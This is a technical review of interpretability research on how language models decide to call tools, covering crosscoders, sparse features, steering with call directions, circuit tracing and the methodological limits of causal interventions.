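Reinforcement learning (RL), which trains a model by rewarding good outputs, can teach a model to call tools more reliably. In *Localizing RL-Induced Tool Use to a Single Crosscoder Feature*, Shportko, Bhokare and colleagues (2026) compared Qwen2.5-3B with ToolRL, the same model after RL on tool calls, to find features that this training adds. Their crosscoders combine the activations of the two models, instead of several layers of one model. In 36 of the 48 crosscoders, they reserved some units for the RL model and some for the base model, and shared the rest. While these crosscoders trained, a mask stopped the reserved units from writing to the other model. The other 12 crosscoders had no reserved units.

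They first replaced a model's activations with the crosscoder's reconstruction and let the model continue. They scored its responses to 100 prompts for "tool correctness", which requires only that the tool name the model gives roughly matches one listed in the prompt. The RL model's score rose from 19% to 50.1% on average, a gain of 31.1 ± 9.7 points (standard deviation across the 48 crosscoders). The base model's score rose from 0% to 6.8%, with a standard deviation of 5.0 points.

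The gain is surprising because a reconstruction loses information. If $e$ is the reconstruction error, the model receives

$$\hat{h} = h - e$$

instead of $h$, so replacing the activation amounts to steering by $-e$. If the errors on tool prompts tend to point away from a call, removing them will push the model towards one. Half of the crosscoders' training examples came from ToolRL's own data, so the reconstruction may well pull activations towards what is typical when a model uses tools. Shportko and colleagues suggest instead that keeping only the strongest units discards noise that gets in the way of tool calls. They note that the gain had almost no correlation with the size of the reconstruction error ($r = 0.08$), which fits either explanation. Subtracting only the average error from the activations would help to separate them. The cut-off at 200 tokens could also matter, because a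 reconstruction that shortened the model's reasoning would let more replies reach the call in time.

All 48 crosscoders improved the RL model's score, by 7 to 64 points. Shportko and colleagues calculate that this is extremely unlikely to be due to chance, but the 48 tests are far from independent because they share one pair of models, the same prompts and the same starting score. The gain in the base model is even weaker evidence. Its outputs named a listed tool in prose but never contained a call in the required format, so the surrounding software would have had nothing to execute. It is also unclear what input the crosscoder's encoder, which normally takes activations from both models, received in this test. If that input included the RL model's activations, the encoder could have passed information from the RL model to the base model.

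### Is one feature enough?

Shportko and colleagues did test a single feature alone, but only by amplifying it. For a feature with activation $f$ and decoder direction $d$, they computed

$$h' = h + (\alpha - 1)\, f\, d$$

Setting $\alpha = 32$ adds 31 times the feature's existing contribution. Amplifying one feature reserved for the RL model, at layer 13, raised tool correctness by 65 points (95% interval: 48 to 82). This was the best result among many combinations of features and strengths on 40 prompts, and the researchers have not repeated it on new prompts. Amplifying a single reserved feature also raised correctness by at least 35 points in seven of the nine layers they tried. They found no suitable feature in the other two.

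The title goes further than this. To show that the effect of RL is localised in one feature, Shportko and colleagues would need to remove the feature and see the tool calls disappear, and they report no such test. Other features can also produce the effect. In a crosscoder without reserved units, amplifying one feature gave 47.5 points and amplifying 33 gave 70. Amplifying 38 shared features together gave 62.5 points. With 40 prompts, the intervals for these results overlap. In the abstract on the conference website, the researchers write that the RL-specific features "causally mediate" tool calling, but in the full paper's abstract they write only "mediate". Either word implies that the effect of training passes through these features, which amplification cannot establish.

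The control for the single feature is not a useful comparison. They amplified units reserved for the base model and found no effect, but the mask sets those units' output into the RL model to zero, so no effect was possible. They describe this control as a check that their code works. Comparing the feature with a random direction of equal length, or with the average difference in activations between tool prompts and other prompts, would have tested whether it does anything special.

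Another problem is that the score can reward calling a function when the user hasn't clearly asked for anything. In their illustration, the prompt lists seven functions for handling lists and text but contains no clear request. Without amplification, the RL model asks what the user wants, but with it, the model writes a request on the user's behalf, to split the numbers 1 to 5 into chunks of two, and calls the matching function. This counts as a success, although it would count as over-calling on Shi and colleagues' benchmark.

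### Sparse features against simpler methods

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared the two approaches on a much larger scale, though not for tool calling. It tested methods for detecting and steering 500 concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, in two Gemma 2 models at two layers each. For detection, it measured how well each method recognised texts that contain the concept. For steering, a language model rated whether the reply included the concept, followed the instruction and read fluently, and *AxBench* combined the ratings into a score from 0 to 2.

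| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Fine-tuning with LoRA | not tested | 0.615 |
| Difference of averages | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Sparse feature, chosen by its published label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Sparse feature, chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | not tested |

The difference of averages beat sparse features at both detecting concepts and steering, while the linear probe beat them only at detection. Choosing the feature with labelled examples, much as Shi and colleagues did, nearly closed the gap in detection but did not improve steering. Prompting was far better at steering than sparse features or either plain direction, and simple word counts detected concepts about as well as the best sparse features.

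Part of the weakness may lie in the labels. Wu, Arora and colleagues took their concepts from automatic descriptions of sparse features, which tend to describe single words and miss broader ideas. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, relabelled the features of Gemma 2 9B by matching them to the tags that users put on Stack Exchange posts, and kept up to 50 of the best matches per forum. On several forums, these features steered about as well as LoRA had in the original benchmark. This is an improvement, but the new concepts all have a good matching feature, whereas the LoRA score comes from the original 500 concepts. Prompting also scored higher on the new concepts than on the originals, and it still beat the sparse features. Jørgensen and Hansen did not test the difference of averages on the new concepts, so their paper lacks the comparison that matters most for tool calls.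 Liu and colleagues also report better steering on this benchmark when they choose features by studying both what activates them and what they promote. Both results suggest that the choice of feature explains much of the poor performance.

The evidence against an advantage is stronger for prediction. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) trained probes on 113 yes-or-no classification tasks. They tested whether adding probes on sparse features to a set of standard probes, then choosing the best probe for each task on validation data, improved performance. With plenty of data, this method chose a sparse probe on 14 tasks, and average performance fell slightly. Adding sparse probes also gave no average gain when there were few training examples or the classes were unbalanced. When some labels were wrong, sparse probes did no better than logistic regression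 on raw activations.

Kantamneni and colleagues also tested the probes on eight tasks where the test texts differed from the training texts, for example by being in another language. Sparse probes often did worse here than logistic regression on the raw activations. An operator who trains a monitor on one set of tools and runs it on another faces the same kind of change. Readable labels helped diagnose some of these failures. On a task about whether a sentence mentions a living room, one of the probe's eight features responded to scientific equipment, and keeping only the most relevant feature raised the AUROC by 0.024. They also used sparse features to find spurious patterns and mislabelled data, but simpler methods could give similar results.

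When labelled examples of calls and non-calls are available, a difference of averages is the sensible starting point for both prediction and steering. But it has no parts to inspect, so Gong and colleagues used transcoder features to trace how their call direction forms.

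## How does the model arrive at the decision to call a tool?

Adding or subtracting the call direction at layer 24 of Qwen3-8B switches the call decision, but that does not explain how the model produces the direction. Gong and colleagues give the fullest account so far, proposing that the scaffold inclines the model to call a tool, that requests for comment activate features that suppress the call, and that later layers turn the result into the call marker. They tested parts of this account by changing the model while it ran. Other parts rest on correlations or on labels they gave features after inspecting them.

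### Which part of the scaffold matters

Gong and colleagues split the scaffold into role instructions, the tool description and the format template, and removed each part in turn from 200 held-out coding prompts. Each request opened with either a comment verb such as "discuss" or a fairly neutral verb such as "consider", "handle" or "process". The table shows the average probability that the reply starts with the marker.

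| Parts kept | Neutral request | Comment request |
|---|---|---|
| Role, tool description and format template | 84.9% | 0.4% |
| Role and format template | 95.2% | 41.1% |
| Role, unrelated text as long as the tool description, and format template | 73.1% | 15.5% |
| Format template only | 100.0% | 99.5% |
| Any tested combination without the format template | below 0.0001% | below 0.0001% |

With the template alone, the model opens a call almost every time, even when the user asks for comment and the prompt lists no tool to call, but it almost never does so without the template. This is probably because the template tells the model to write each call as JSON between two markers and is the only part of the scaffold that contains those markers. The test therefore can't separate the effect of the instruction from the effect of having the marker in the prompt. It also identifies calls only by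 the marker, so it would miss a call in another format, such as plain JSON.

The other two parts make the model selective. Adding the role instructions to the template lowers the probability on comment requests from 99.5% to 41.1%, and adding the tool description lowers it to 0.4%. Unrelated text of the same length lowers the probability on both kinds of request by 22 to 26 points and barely changes the difference between them. So the description's content seems to matter more for selectivity than its length.

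A model's dependence on one template may vary with its training. *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes a family of open models trained on a mix of three formats for tool descriptions and three for tool calls, to keep the models from overfitting to one syntax. None of the seven models that Gong and colleagues studied belongs to this family, so it is unclear whether such training weakens the template's effect.

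### Is calling the default?

Other evidence also suggests that models lean towards calling tools when they are available. In *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026), Qwen3-1.7B made 864 calls on 750 easy tasks under a neutral prompt, and Llama-3.3-70B made 1,482. Gong and colleagues claim more specifically that action requests leave this tendency largely unchanged, while comment requests suppress it.

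Whether action verbs or comment verbs affect tool calls more depends on the baseline. On 300 tasks with the full scaffold, Qwen3-8B opened a call on 86.7% of requests with a neutral verb, 100% with an action verb and 0% with a comment verb. It opened a call on 32.3% of requests with only the coding task and no verb. Compared with a neutral verb, a comment verb removes more calls than an action verb adds, but compared with no verb, the action verb has the larger effect. Neutral verbs like "handle" and "process" may already imply action.

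Percentages also hide the strength of an action verb's effect, because a rate of 86.7% has little room to rise. Log-odds have no such ceiling. The average call probability was 0.855 for neutral verbs, 0.9993 for action verbs and 0.008 for comment verbs, so an action verb raises the log-odds of a call by about 5.5 and a comment verb lowers them by about 6.6. These figures are rough, since a few unusual prompts can dominate an average probability near 0 or 1, but they suggest that action verbs affect the decision nearly as strongly as comment verbs do.

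The effect of a verb also depends on the tool. When the only tool wrote files, the model opened a call on all 100 requests that began with "Write" and on 4 of 100 that began with "Review". When the only tool submitted reviews, it opened a call on all of the "Review" requests and on 34 of the "Write" requests. So "Review" suppresses calls when the available tool can't carry out a review, not in general.

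### Layers 20 to 23

To find where the call direction forms, Gong and colleagues measured how far apart the two kinds of request are along it at each layer. With $\hat\mu$ as the call direction scaled to length 1, and $h^{(l)}$ as the activation at the last prompt token, the average gap over $N$ pairs is

$$g_l = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \big(h^{(l)}(x_i^c) - h^{(l)}(x_i^*)\big)\cdot \hat\mu$$

where $x^c$ is the action request and $x^*$ the matching comment request. The gap stays near zero for the first fifteen layers, grows a little in the middle layers and rises sharply in layers 20 to 23. By layer 24 it is about 60.

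Information about the verb is present as early as layer 1, where a probe at the last prompt token could tell the two kinds of request apart with an AUROC above 0.9. But when the activation is converted directly into token scores, the marker's logit does not clearly differ between them until layer 27. Between those layers, the model turns this distinction into a state that determines the call.

Every component adds its output to the residual stream, so the researchers could project each output onto $\hat\mu$ and compare contributions. In layers 20 to 23, feed-forward blocks supplied 77.7% of the signal and attention heads 22.3%. The largest contribution, 22.5, came from the feed-forward block in layer 23. Attention still matters, because only attention can bring information about the verb to the last token.

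### Features that suppress the call

Gong and colleagues then used transcoders to split the output of these four feed-forward blocks into 655,360 features. They scored each feature $f$ by how much it contributes to the gap:

$$\kappa_f = (\bar a_f^{\,c} - \bar a_f^{\,*})\,(w_f \cdot \hat\mu)$$

Here $\bar a_f^{\,c}$ and $\bar a_f^{\,*}$ are the feature's average activations on action and comment requests, and $w_f$ is the direction it writes. Suppose a feature averages 10 on comment requests and 0 on action requests, and $w_f \cdot \hat\mu = -0.2$. Its score is $(0-10)\times(-0.2) = 2$. A feature that averages 0 on comment requests and 10 on action requests, with a projection of $+0.2$, also scores 2. Both features widen the gap equally, but the first pushes comment requests away from a call, while the second pushes action requests towards one.

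To distinguish these cases, they summed the absolute scores, $|\kappa_f|$, separately for features that are more active on comment requests and for those more active on action requests.

| Layer | More active on comment requests | More active on action requests | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.24 | 0.93 | 0.26 |
| 21 | 1.47 | 1.10 | 1.34 |
| 22 | 1.85 | 1.33 | 1.39 |
| 23 | 5.98 | 1.43 | 4.18 |

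The totals are 9.54 and 4.79. Some features don't fit either of the two cases above, for instance because they are more active on comment requests but push towards a call. The comparison still holds, because the difference between the two totals always equals the net contribution of features that write against the call direction minus that of features that write along it. Suppression therefore contributes more to the gap than promotion does, mainly because of layer 23. But features that are more active on action requests account for a third of the combined total, which is a large share if action requests merely leave the tendency unchanged.

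We can't answer that question from the scores, because they compare the two kinds of request only with each other. We would also need to measure how active the suppressor features are on neutral requests. If they are nearly inactive there, comment requests add suppression that is mostly absent by default. If they are half active, comment requests add suppression and action requests remove some.

The features also seem to account for only part of the signal. In layer 23, even if every feature widened the gap, together they would contribute at most 7.4, while the feed-forward block contributes 22.5. If the two figures are on the same scale, as their definitions suggest, at least two thirds of the block's contribution comes from the part of its output that the transcoder fails to reconstruct. Gong and colleagues do not discuss this difference.

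The names of the features are weaker evidence than their scores. The researchers took the 80 highest-scoring and 80 lowest-scoring features in each layer, 640 in total. Fixed rules sorted 426 of them into four families, based on the words each feature promotes, the verbs in its strongest examples, and the pattern of its activation and direction. The family with the largest total contribution has 115 features, which the researchers describe as representing analysis requests and the idea that a tool is unnecessary. One of them, in layer 23, responds most strongly to "Discuss" and "Explore" requests and promotes words such as "none", "neither" and "nothing". Of the 115, 102 are more active on comment requests and write against the call direction. But the sorting rules used that pattern, so the family's tendency to suppress tool calls is partly a result of how the features were sorted.

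### Testing the suppressors

Removing features gives more direct evidence. Gong and colleagues picked the five features with the largest suppressive scores on their training pairs and set their outputs to zero at the last prompt token. On 200 held-out comment requests, the tool-call rate rose from 3.0% to 25.5%. When they removed five random features from the same layers instead, the rate was 2.5%.

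The result shows that the five features suppress some tool calls, but the control is weak. Most of the 655,360 features are probably inactive at any given token, so removing random ones changes almost nothing. Removing five equally active features would be a stricter control. Even with the five features removed, three quarters of the comment requests still got a text reply, and the removal closed only 8.8% of the gap.

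In a second experiment, the researchers replaced the outputs of all four feed-forward blocks at the last prompt token with those from the paired prompt. Comment requests given the outputs from action requests led to a call 95.0% of the time. Action requests given the outputs from comment requests still led to a call 93.0% of the time, down from 100%. The replaced outputs include everything the suppressor features write, so suppression from these blocks is not enough to stop most calls when the user asks for action.

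One possible explanation is that the boundary between a call and a text reply lies close to the comment end of the range. On a scale where the average comment request is at 0 and the average action request is at 60, the replacement moved action requests down to about 16, and most still led to a call. A boundary near 0 would also explain why removing the five features flipped 22.5% of the decisions on comment requests, even though it moved those requests up only to about 5, or 8.8% of the gap. This would fit the view that calling is the default, since only requests near the bottom of the range get a text reply.

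After replacing the outputs, Gong and colleagues reset only the activation's position along the call direction at layer 24. This restored the original decisions, with calls on 100% of action requests and none of the comment requests. When they instead reset everything except that position, the model called a tool on 58.0% of action requests and 99.5% of comment requests. The four blocks therefore affect the decision mainly through this position. The rest of the activation also has an effect, since resetting it lowered calls on action requests from 93.0% to 58.0%.

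### From the call state to the marker

After layer 24, the model still has to turn the state into the marker. To find the components that do this, the researchers first measured how much each attention head's output adds directly to the marker's logit, ignoring effects through later layers. They then copied each head's output from the action request into the comment request and counted how many replies switched to a tool call. They describe the first three heads in the table as reading the scaffold.

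| Head | Extra direct contribution on action requests | Comment requests that switched to a call |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 29, head 9 | 4.15 | 17.8% |
| Layer 33, head 11 | 3.32 | 0.0% |
| Layer 33, head 29 | 7.91 | 4.9% |
| Layer 25, head 6 | 0.06 | 36.9% |
| Layer 28, head 3 | 0.26 | 32.5% |
| Layer 26, head 14 | 0.04 | 20.7% |

On action requests, the attention of the first three heads shifts from the role instructions to the format template, although the scaffold is identical in both prompts. Adding the call direction at layer 24 to comment requests raised the heads' direct contributions almost to their level on action requests. For head 29 in layer 33, the contribution rose from 11.1 to 24.4, compared with 24.6 on action requests. The call state therefore controls what these heads write. But the two heads in layer 33 hardly change the decision when patched alone. The heads with the largest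 effect on the decision add almost nothing to the marker directly, so they must work through later layers.

The claim that the three heads take the marker from the template is an interpretation of their attention patterns. Testing it would mean blocking their attention to the template and checking whether their contribution falls. Attention alone can mislead. *Looking Is Not Picking* (2026) measured how much attention models pay to each tool's description in the prompt. When a model picked the wrong tool on BFCL, the correct tool's description received the most attention in 80% of cases, against 21% expected by chance, so a model can attend most to one tool and call another. In the same study, moving or repeating the correct tool's description fixed at most 23% of these failures, while interventions on attention or on the residual stream fixed 59% to 91%. Those interventions pointed the model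 to the correct tool, so their success doesn't locate the cause of the failures.

Several feed-forward blocks also help to produce the marker. In the comparison of components, copying the output of the layer 34 block switched 49.7% of comment requests to a call, the most of any block, and copying the output of the layer 27 block switched 48.7%. Most of the layer 34 block's effect can be reproduced with one feature, which responds to the boundaries of tool descriptions. Restoring that feature alone gave calls on 37.0% of comment requests, compared with 41.0% when the whole block's output was copied on the same prompts. The feature's average activation was 67.6 on comment requests and 124.4 on action requests. Adding the call direction at layer 24 raised its average on comment requests to 126.0. These interventions tested the causal links from the call state to the feature and from the feature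 to the marker, but the feature's label comes from inspection.

### What recurs in other models

Gong and colleagues looked for the same pattern in six other models. In all seven, features more active on comment requests contributed more to the gap than those more active on action requests, but the ratio varied from 3.26 on Qwen3-4B to 1.30 on Qwen3.5-9B. The asymmetry in Qwen3.5-9B is slight, since features more active on action requests supply over 40% of the total. In the five models where the researchers report the comparison, feed-forward blocks contributed 2.1 to 7.5 times as much as attention.

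Attention to the scaffold also increased on action requests in every model, but in Mistral-Small and Granite the researchers measured attention to the tool descriptions rather than the format template, so this isn't quite the same finding. They report each model's largest average shift among the heads they measured, which favours a positive result. More importantly, Qwen3-8B is the only model in which they removed suppressor features, swapped feed-forward outputs and restored the late feature. They tested interventions with the call direction in all seven models, but the evidence on how that direction forms is correlational in the six models other than Qwen3-8B.

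### How tool selection compares

Wu and colleagues looked for the components behind tool selection. They ran pairs of requests that need different tools, copied the output of one attention head or feed-forward layer from one run into the other, and measured how much the original tool's score fell. On Gemma 3 4B, the strongest head had about three times the effect of the strongest feed-forward layer, and the two strongest heads were in layer 17. On Qwen 3 4B, the strongest head and the strongest feed-forward layer had about the same effect.

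They also copied each layer's output at chosen tokens and measured how much of the gap between the two tools' scores this restored. At the last prompt token, copying the attention output restored 44% of the gap at layer 23 of Gemma and 41% at layer 24 of Qwen. Copying the feed-forward output at the same layers and token restored 2% and 3%. For the decision to call a tool in Qwen3-4B, by contrast, Gong and colleagues found that feed-forward blocks supply about twice as much of the signal as attention.

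One plausible reason is that naming a tool requires information from elsewhere in the prompt, which only attention can fetch, while the difference between "write" and "discuss" is present at the last token almost from the start. The measurements are too different to confirm this. Gong and colleagues credit a component for writing along one direction, whereas Wu and colleagues measure how copying a component's output affects the final score. That effect can be negative. For example, copying the last feed-forward layer's output widened the gap between the tools' scores by 24% in both models, because that layer lowers the score of whichever tool is ahead, so the copied output lowers the other tool's score instead.

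Wu and colleagues say the heads and layers they found are "not a complete circuit", meaning not a set of components that could produce the choice by itself.

### How many components the decision needs

Gong and colleagues searched for a circuit behind the call decision in two ways. The first method discards connections between components if patching them has little effect. On Qwen3-8B, it left a core of 18 components. Copying their outputs from the action request into the comment request restored the full difference in the model's score for a call. But random sets of the same size restored 97.7% of it, so this result is weak evidence that these 18 components matter in particular. Replacing the core's outputs in the action request with those from the comment request removed only 60% of the difference on Qwen3-8B and 41% on Qwen3-14B. Much of the computation therefore runs through other components.

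The second method ranks the connections by their estimated effect and keeps only the top ones. With 2,000 connections, the circuit already contained all 18 core components but recovered none of the difference between the two kinds of request. It recovered 45% with 20,000 connections and 81% with 100,000, but by then it included 1,075 components, about nine tenths of the model's attention heads and feed-forward blocks.

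## What can a successful intervention still fail to show?

Adding the call direction to Qwen3-8B makes it start a tool call even when the user asks only for comment. This shows that the intervention can trigger a call, but not that the model could reach such a state by itself, that it normally uses this direction, or that the resulting call would achieve anything. Most of these doubts come from older debates about interpretability methods. Each could be settled by experiment, but few studies of tool use have run the experiments.

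### Activations the model would not produce itself

A model's later layers learned to process the activations that occurred in training, so their response to an unusual activation may reveal little about how they normally work. Grant and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, show that even patching, which only uses values from real runs, can produce activations outside the normal range. Suppose the normal activations for one kind of request fill a disk of radius 1. The points (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9) both lie inside it. Copying the first number of the first point into the second gives (0.9, 0.9), which is about 1.27 from the centre and so outside the disk. They prove that enough patches are bound to produce an activation outside the normal range.

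Steering with a difference of averages mixes activations in the same way. When Gong and colleagues add the call direction to the activation for a "discuss" request, the activation's position along that direction becomes typical of "write" requests, while the rest of it stays typical of "discuss" requests. The model may never produce this combination without steering.

A strong push can also move a question outside the normal range along the call direction itself. Chen and colleagues raised the call rate of Qwen3-4B far more by steering at $\alpha = +2$ than by holding questions at positions up to three standard deviations above the average. If the positions are normally distributed, the averages of the top and bottom tenths are at most about 3.5 standard deviations apart, so $\alpha = +2$ could shift every question by as much as seven standard deviations. Holding a position fixed also erases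 variation between questions, which may explain part of the difference in call rates. Leaving the normal range is less of a concern for Gemma 4 E4B, where holding questions two standard deviations above the average was enough to produce a call on every one.

An intervention can push activations outside their normal range and still give a valid result. If the unusual part of an activation lies in directions that later layers ignore, it has no effect on the tool call. The unusual part is a problem when it triggers a computation that the model doesn't otherwise use.

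### A path that is normally idle

Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, trace this objection to Makelov and colleagues, who built a case in which patching part of an activation works through a dormant path. An invented example shows how this can happen. Let the activation be $(x, y)$, where $x$ is 1 on requests that lead to a call and −1 on the others, and $y$ is always 0. The next layer ignores $x$ and would open a call if $y$ rose above 0.5. The model's real decision takes some other route. A researcher now copies the position along the diagonal from a request with a call into one without:

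$$(-1, 0) + \Big(\tfrac{1}{\sqrt 2} - \big(-\tfrac{1}{\sqrt 2}\big)\Big)\tfrac{(1, 1)}{\sqrt 2} = (0, 1)$$

The model starts a tool call because $y$ is now 1. The diagonal separates the two kinds of request because of $x$ and changes the output because of $y$, even though ordinary requests never change $y$.

Copying the whole activation would give $(1, 0)$ and no call, so a useful first check is whether part of an activation has a larger effect than the whole. In the tool-use results, it does not. In Gong and colleagues' main test, the call direction and the whole activation each produced a call on every prompt. Wu and colleagues patched only the part that lies along the direction from one tool's vector to another's, and this had 30% to 84% of the effect of the full patch.

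Passing that check doesn't rule out an idle path, so Liu and Chen built models in which they knew the answer. They added units to GPT-2 small, two Pythia models and Qwen2.5-7B. Each unit activates only above a threshold that no benchmark prompt reaches:

$$a(x) = \text{ReLU}(u^\top x - b), \qquad b = \max_{x' \in \mathcal{D}} u^\top x' + \delta$$

Here $x$ is the input to a later feed-forward block, $u$ is the direction the unit responds to, $\mathcal{D}$ is the set of benchmark prompts, and $\delta$ is a small margin. The models therefore behave as before on those prompts. Liu and Chen ran about 1.4 million interventions on two tasks, verb agreement and the choice between "he" and "she". They then switched off the added units to see which successes depended on them.

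Distance from normal activations turned out to be a poor warning. On the pronoun task, the distance to the nearest normal activation identified successes through an added path with an AUROC of 0.21 to 0.46, which is worse than guessing. Those interventions tended to lie closer to normal activations than the others did. Liu and Chen propose a test on the later layers instead. They record the range of each later neuron on ordinary prompts that give the same answer, repeat the intervention with the neurons held inside those ranges, and measure how much of the decision disappears:

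$$\text{HPC} = \frac{\max\big(0,\ \text{sign}(D)\,(D - D_{\text{held}})\big)}{\text{median}\,|D|}$$

$D$ is the difference between the logits of the two possible answers. If an intervention produces a margin of 4 and the margin falls to 1 when the neurons are held in range, the drop is 3. With a typical margin of 5 on ordinary prompts, the score is (4 − 1)/5 = 0.6. The test worked well when the added path drove single neurons outside their range, with an AUROC of 0.82 to 1.00. When every neuron stayed in range and only the combination was unusual, the AUROC fell to between 0.39 and 0.70 on the three larger models. A refined version helped in some of these cases, but Liu and Chen regard the problem as open.

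The risk is greatest when a researcher searches for a direction that changes the output. Liu and Chen trained directions to do this. On the pronoun task, when the added paths drove single neurons out of range, 81% to 100% of the successes relied mainly on those paths. The risk is smaller for call directions and tool vectors because they are averages. But researchers still do a milder search when they try many layers or strengths and keep the best. In their paper on steering at headings, Chen and colleagues tested every layer of each model and chose one based on how far the number of tool calls fell.

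In models without added units, Liu and Chen found almost no successes that relied on neurons outside their normal range, except in Qwen2.5-7B. There, about 30% of the verb-agreement successes relied on such neurons when they trained a direction at the last token and barred it from the genuine direction. Most tool-use studies also intervene at the last prompt token. The same test would work for tool calls. A researcher could record each later neuron's range on unsteered requests that lead to a call, steer a "discuss" request while holding those neurons in range, and count the calls that remain.

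### Different directions with the same effect

Adding $\alpha v$ to the model's activation, for small $\alpha$, changes the logit of the call marker by about $\alpha\, g \cdot v$, where $g$ is the gradient of that logit. If $g = (1, 1, 0)$, then the vectors $(2, 0, 0)$, $(0, 2, 0)$ and $(2, 0, 7)$ all raise the logit by about $2\alpha$. A test that measures only the marker therefore can't show which of them the model uses.

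Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, extend the argument to the logits of all tokens. To a first approximation, steering changes these logits by $\alpha J v$, where $J$ is the matrix of their gradients. If $J v_0 = 0$ for some direction $v_0$, then $v + v_0$ has the same effect as $v$. The proof holds for one prompt at a time, because $J$ changes with the prompt. Two vectors are interchangeable on all prompts only if $J$ maps their difference to zero on every one.

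Their experiments are less convincing than their argument. They steered Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 3B towards traits such as formality and politeness, then added a random vector of length 1 at right angles to the steering vector. The replies hardly changed, with an average standardised difference of about 0.12 to 0.13, where values below 0.2 conventionally count as negligible. But a vector of length 1 may be tiny beside the activations in a middle layer, so it might have had little effect whatever its direction. They also compared two ways of extracting a steering vector. The resulting vectors pointed in quite different directions, with cosines from −0.54 to 0.32, yet had similar effects. Vectors can also have similar effects because all of them are weak, so this comparison is informative only where each vector clearly changes the replies.

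Steering with tool vectors can switch a model's call to the target tool even when the vectors carry only the tools' domains. One of Wu and colleagues' tool lists, from the ToolBench benchmark, has three tools in each of five domains, and all names in a domain start with the same token. They steered once with the difference between two tool vectors and once with the difference between two domain averages. On three models, both directions switched the call to the target tool on exactly the same pairs. Steering between tools in the same domain never worked on the pairs tested.

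The choice of direction matters, however. In the heading experiments, a probe's direction separated the two kinds of step better than the difference of averages but controlled the calls much less. A difference of averages also has the advantage of coming from the model's own activations. To test whether the model uses that direction, a researcher can take the natural difference between two requests, split it into the part along the direction and the remainder, and patch each separately. Wu and colleagues did this on five models and found that the remainder also contributed, so their direction is one of several that affect tool selection.

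A related objection concerns causal abstraction, which matches parts of a network to the steps of a proposed algorithm and tests the match by swapping values in both. Liu and Chen cite a proof by Sutter and colleagues that a sufficiently flexible map can match any network to any algorithm. A successful swap is therefore informative only if the map is simple. The proof doesn't undermine the evidence for call directions, because a single direction is about as simple as a map can be, but it would matter for a trained nonlinear map.

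### When another component takes over

Suppose two attention heads each detect that a request needs current facts, and either alone can trigger a search. Removing one changes nothing, though both matter. Later components can also respond to the loss and partly make up for it, which is called self-repair. Wu and colleagues found that the last feed-forward layer in Gemma 3 4B and Qwen 3 4B lowers the score of whichever tool is ahead, which could have this effect. If an ablation reduces the leading tool's score, the layer probably lowers it by less than before, which would hide part of the ablation's effect.

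An intervention can also raise the marker's score without producing a call. Gong and colleagues took the Qwen3-8B head that adds the most extra support for the marker on action requests and copied its output into comment requests, but the model rarely made a call. Later layers may have offset the head's contribution, or a text token may still have had the highest score. Measuring the logits of the marker and the top competing token would distinguish these explanations, which counting calls can't do.

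These problems matter only when an ablation has little effect on the calls, as when Shi and colleagues halved the activations of their call features. On When2Call, the models asked for missing information 2 to 11 points more often and made needed calls 2 to 7 points less often. The remaining activation, or other features, could have sustained the other calls, so the result sets no upper limit on how much the features matter. A better test would set the features to zero, first one at a time and then together, and check whether other components become more active. If the joint effect is much larger than the sum of the single ones, the features were compensating for one another.

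### Prompts chosen because they show the effect

Gong and colleagues kept only pairs of coding prompts in which changing the verb changed the decision. If this happens on 40 of 100 tasks and the call direction then works on all 40, the success rate is 100%, but the other 60 tasks are untested, and the model may decide those in a different way. The filter is reasonable for finding a mechanism, since a pair with no contrast gives nothing to trace, but the filtered results don't support a claim about coding requests in general. Their tests on other tools and on requests without verbs help, but these also start from requests that already led to a call or from matched pairs.

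Shi and colleagues excluded replies in which the model answered directly or said it couldn't help, which removed 738 of 3,652 replies for Qwen3.5-4B. The features that separate tool calls from requests for information may not separate tool calls from these other replies. They also selected the features using the full evaluation split of When2Call, which seems to include the prompts on which they later tested steering. Their transfer test on ACEBench avoids this overlap, but it has only 100 requests per model.

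Even with held-out prompts, a large number of trials can come from a small sample. Wu and colleagues tested 210 ordered pairs of tools using only 15 held-out requests, one per tool, steering each towards the 14 other tools. Choosing different held-out requests changed the success rate by up to 19 points. When they allowed for the repeated target tools, the uncertainty grew to about 20 points either way. Researchers can address this by steering a random sample of requests, including those where the model already behaves as intended, and reporting the change over all of them.

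### A first token and a finished action

The first token matters most for stopping a tool call, because software has nothing to execute if the model never opens one. Producing a useful call takes more than a correct first token. Wu and colleagues scored steered calls on both the first token of the tool's name and the full name. As they increased the list from 15 to 150 tools, the first token was right nearly every time, but accuracy on the full name fell from 63–75% to 20–25%. Most of the wrong names began with the target's first word but belonged to another tool.

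A steered model can name the intended tool and still give it useless arguments. When Gemma 3 4B was steered from the translation tool to the calculator on the request "Translate hello to French", it passed `translate('hello', 'fr')` as the expression to calculate. The call has the right structure, but an ordinary calculator couldn't evaluate the expression.

The heading experiments show that the number of calls can also mislead. On vague requests, Llama-3.1-8B had to ask the user for missing details. Without intervention, it made 3.77 tool calls per request and scored 54.8 on the first of two measures of recovered details. Ablating the vector raised the number of calls to 4.20, but the score fell to 15.5. Adding the vector cut the calls to 1.32, and the score fell to 16.3. Because both interventions lowered the score by about the same amount, they probably damaged something besides the model's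 tendency to ask, and only a score for the completed task can reveal that damage.

### Control without explanation

Steering can change a model's behaviour without explaining it, if it adds something that was not a cause of the original behaviour. For example, raising the logit of the call marker directly would produce a call, but it wouldn't explain why the model makes calls on its own. Similarly, Shi and colleagues' push towards no call would reduce false calls whether or not the offset they measured had caused those calls.

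In the heading paper, the vector points from tool steps towards reasoning steps, so adding it suppresses tool calls. Most tool steps in unsteered runs have a negative component along this vector. Ablation sets that component to zero, which should move these steps towards reasoning and reduce calls, but calls increased. Chen and colleagues point out that each changed step affects all later ones, so the unsteered runs are not directly comparable, and they do not determine why calls increased.

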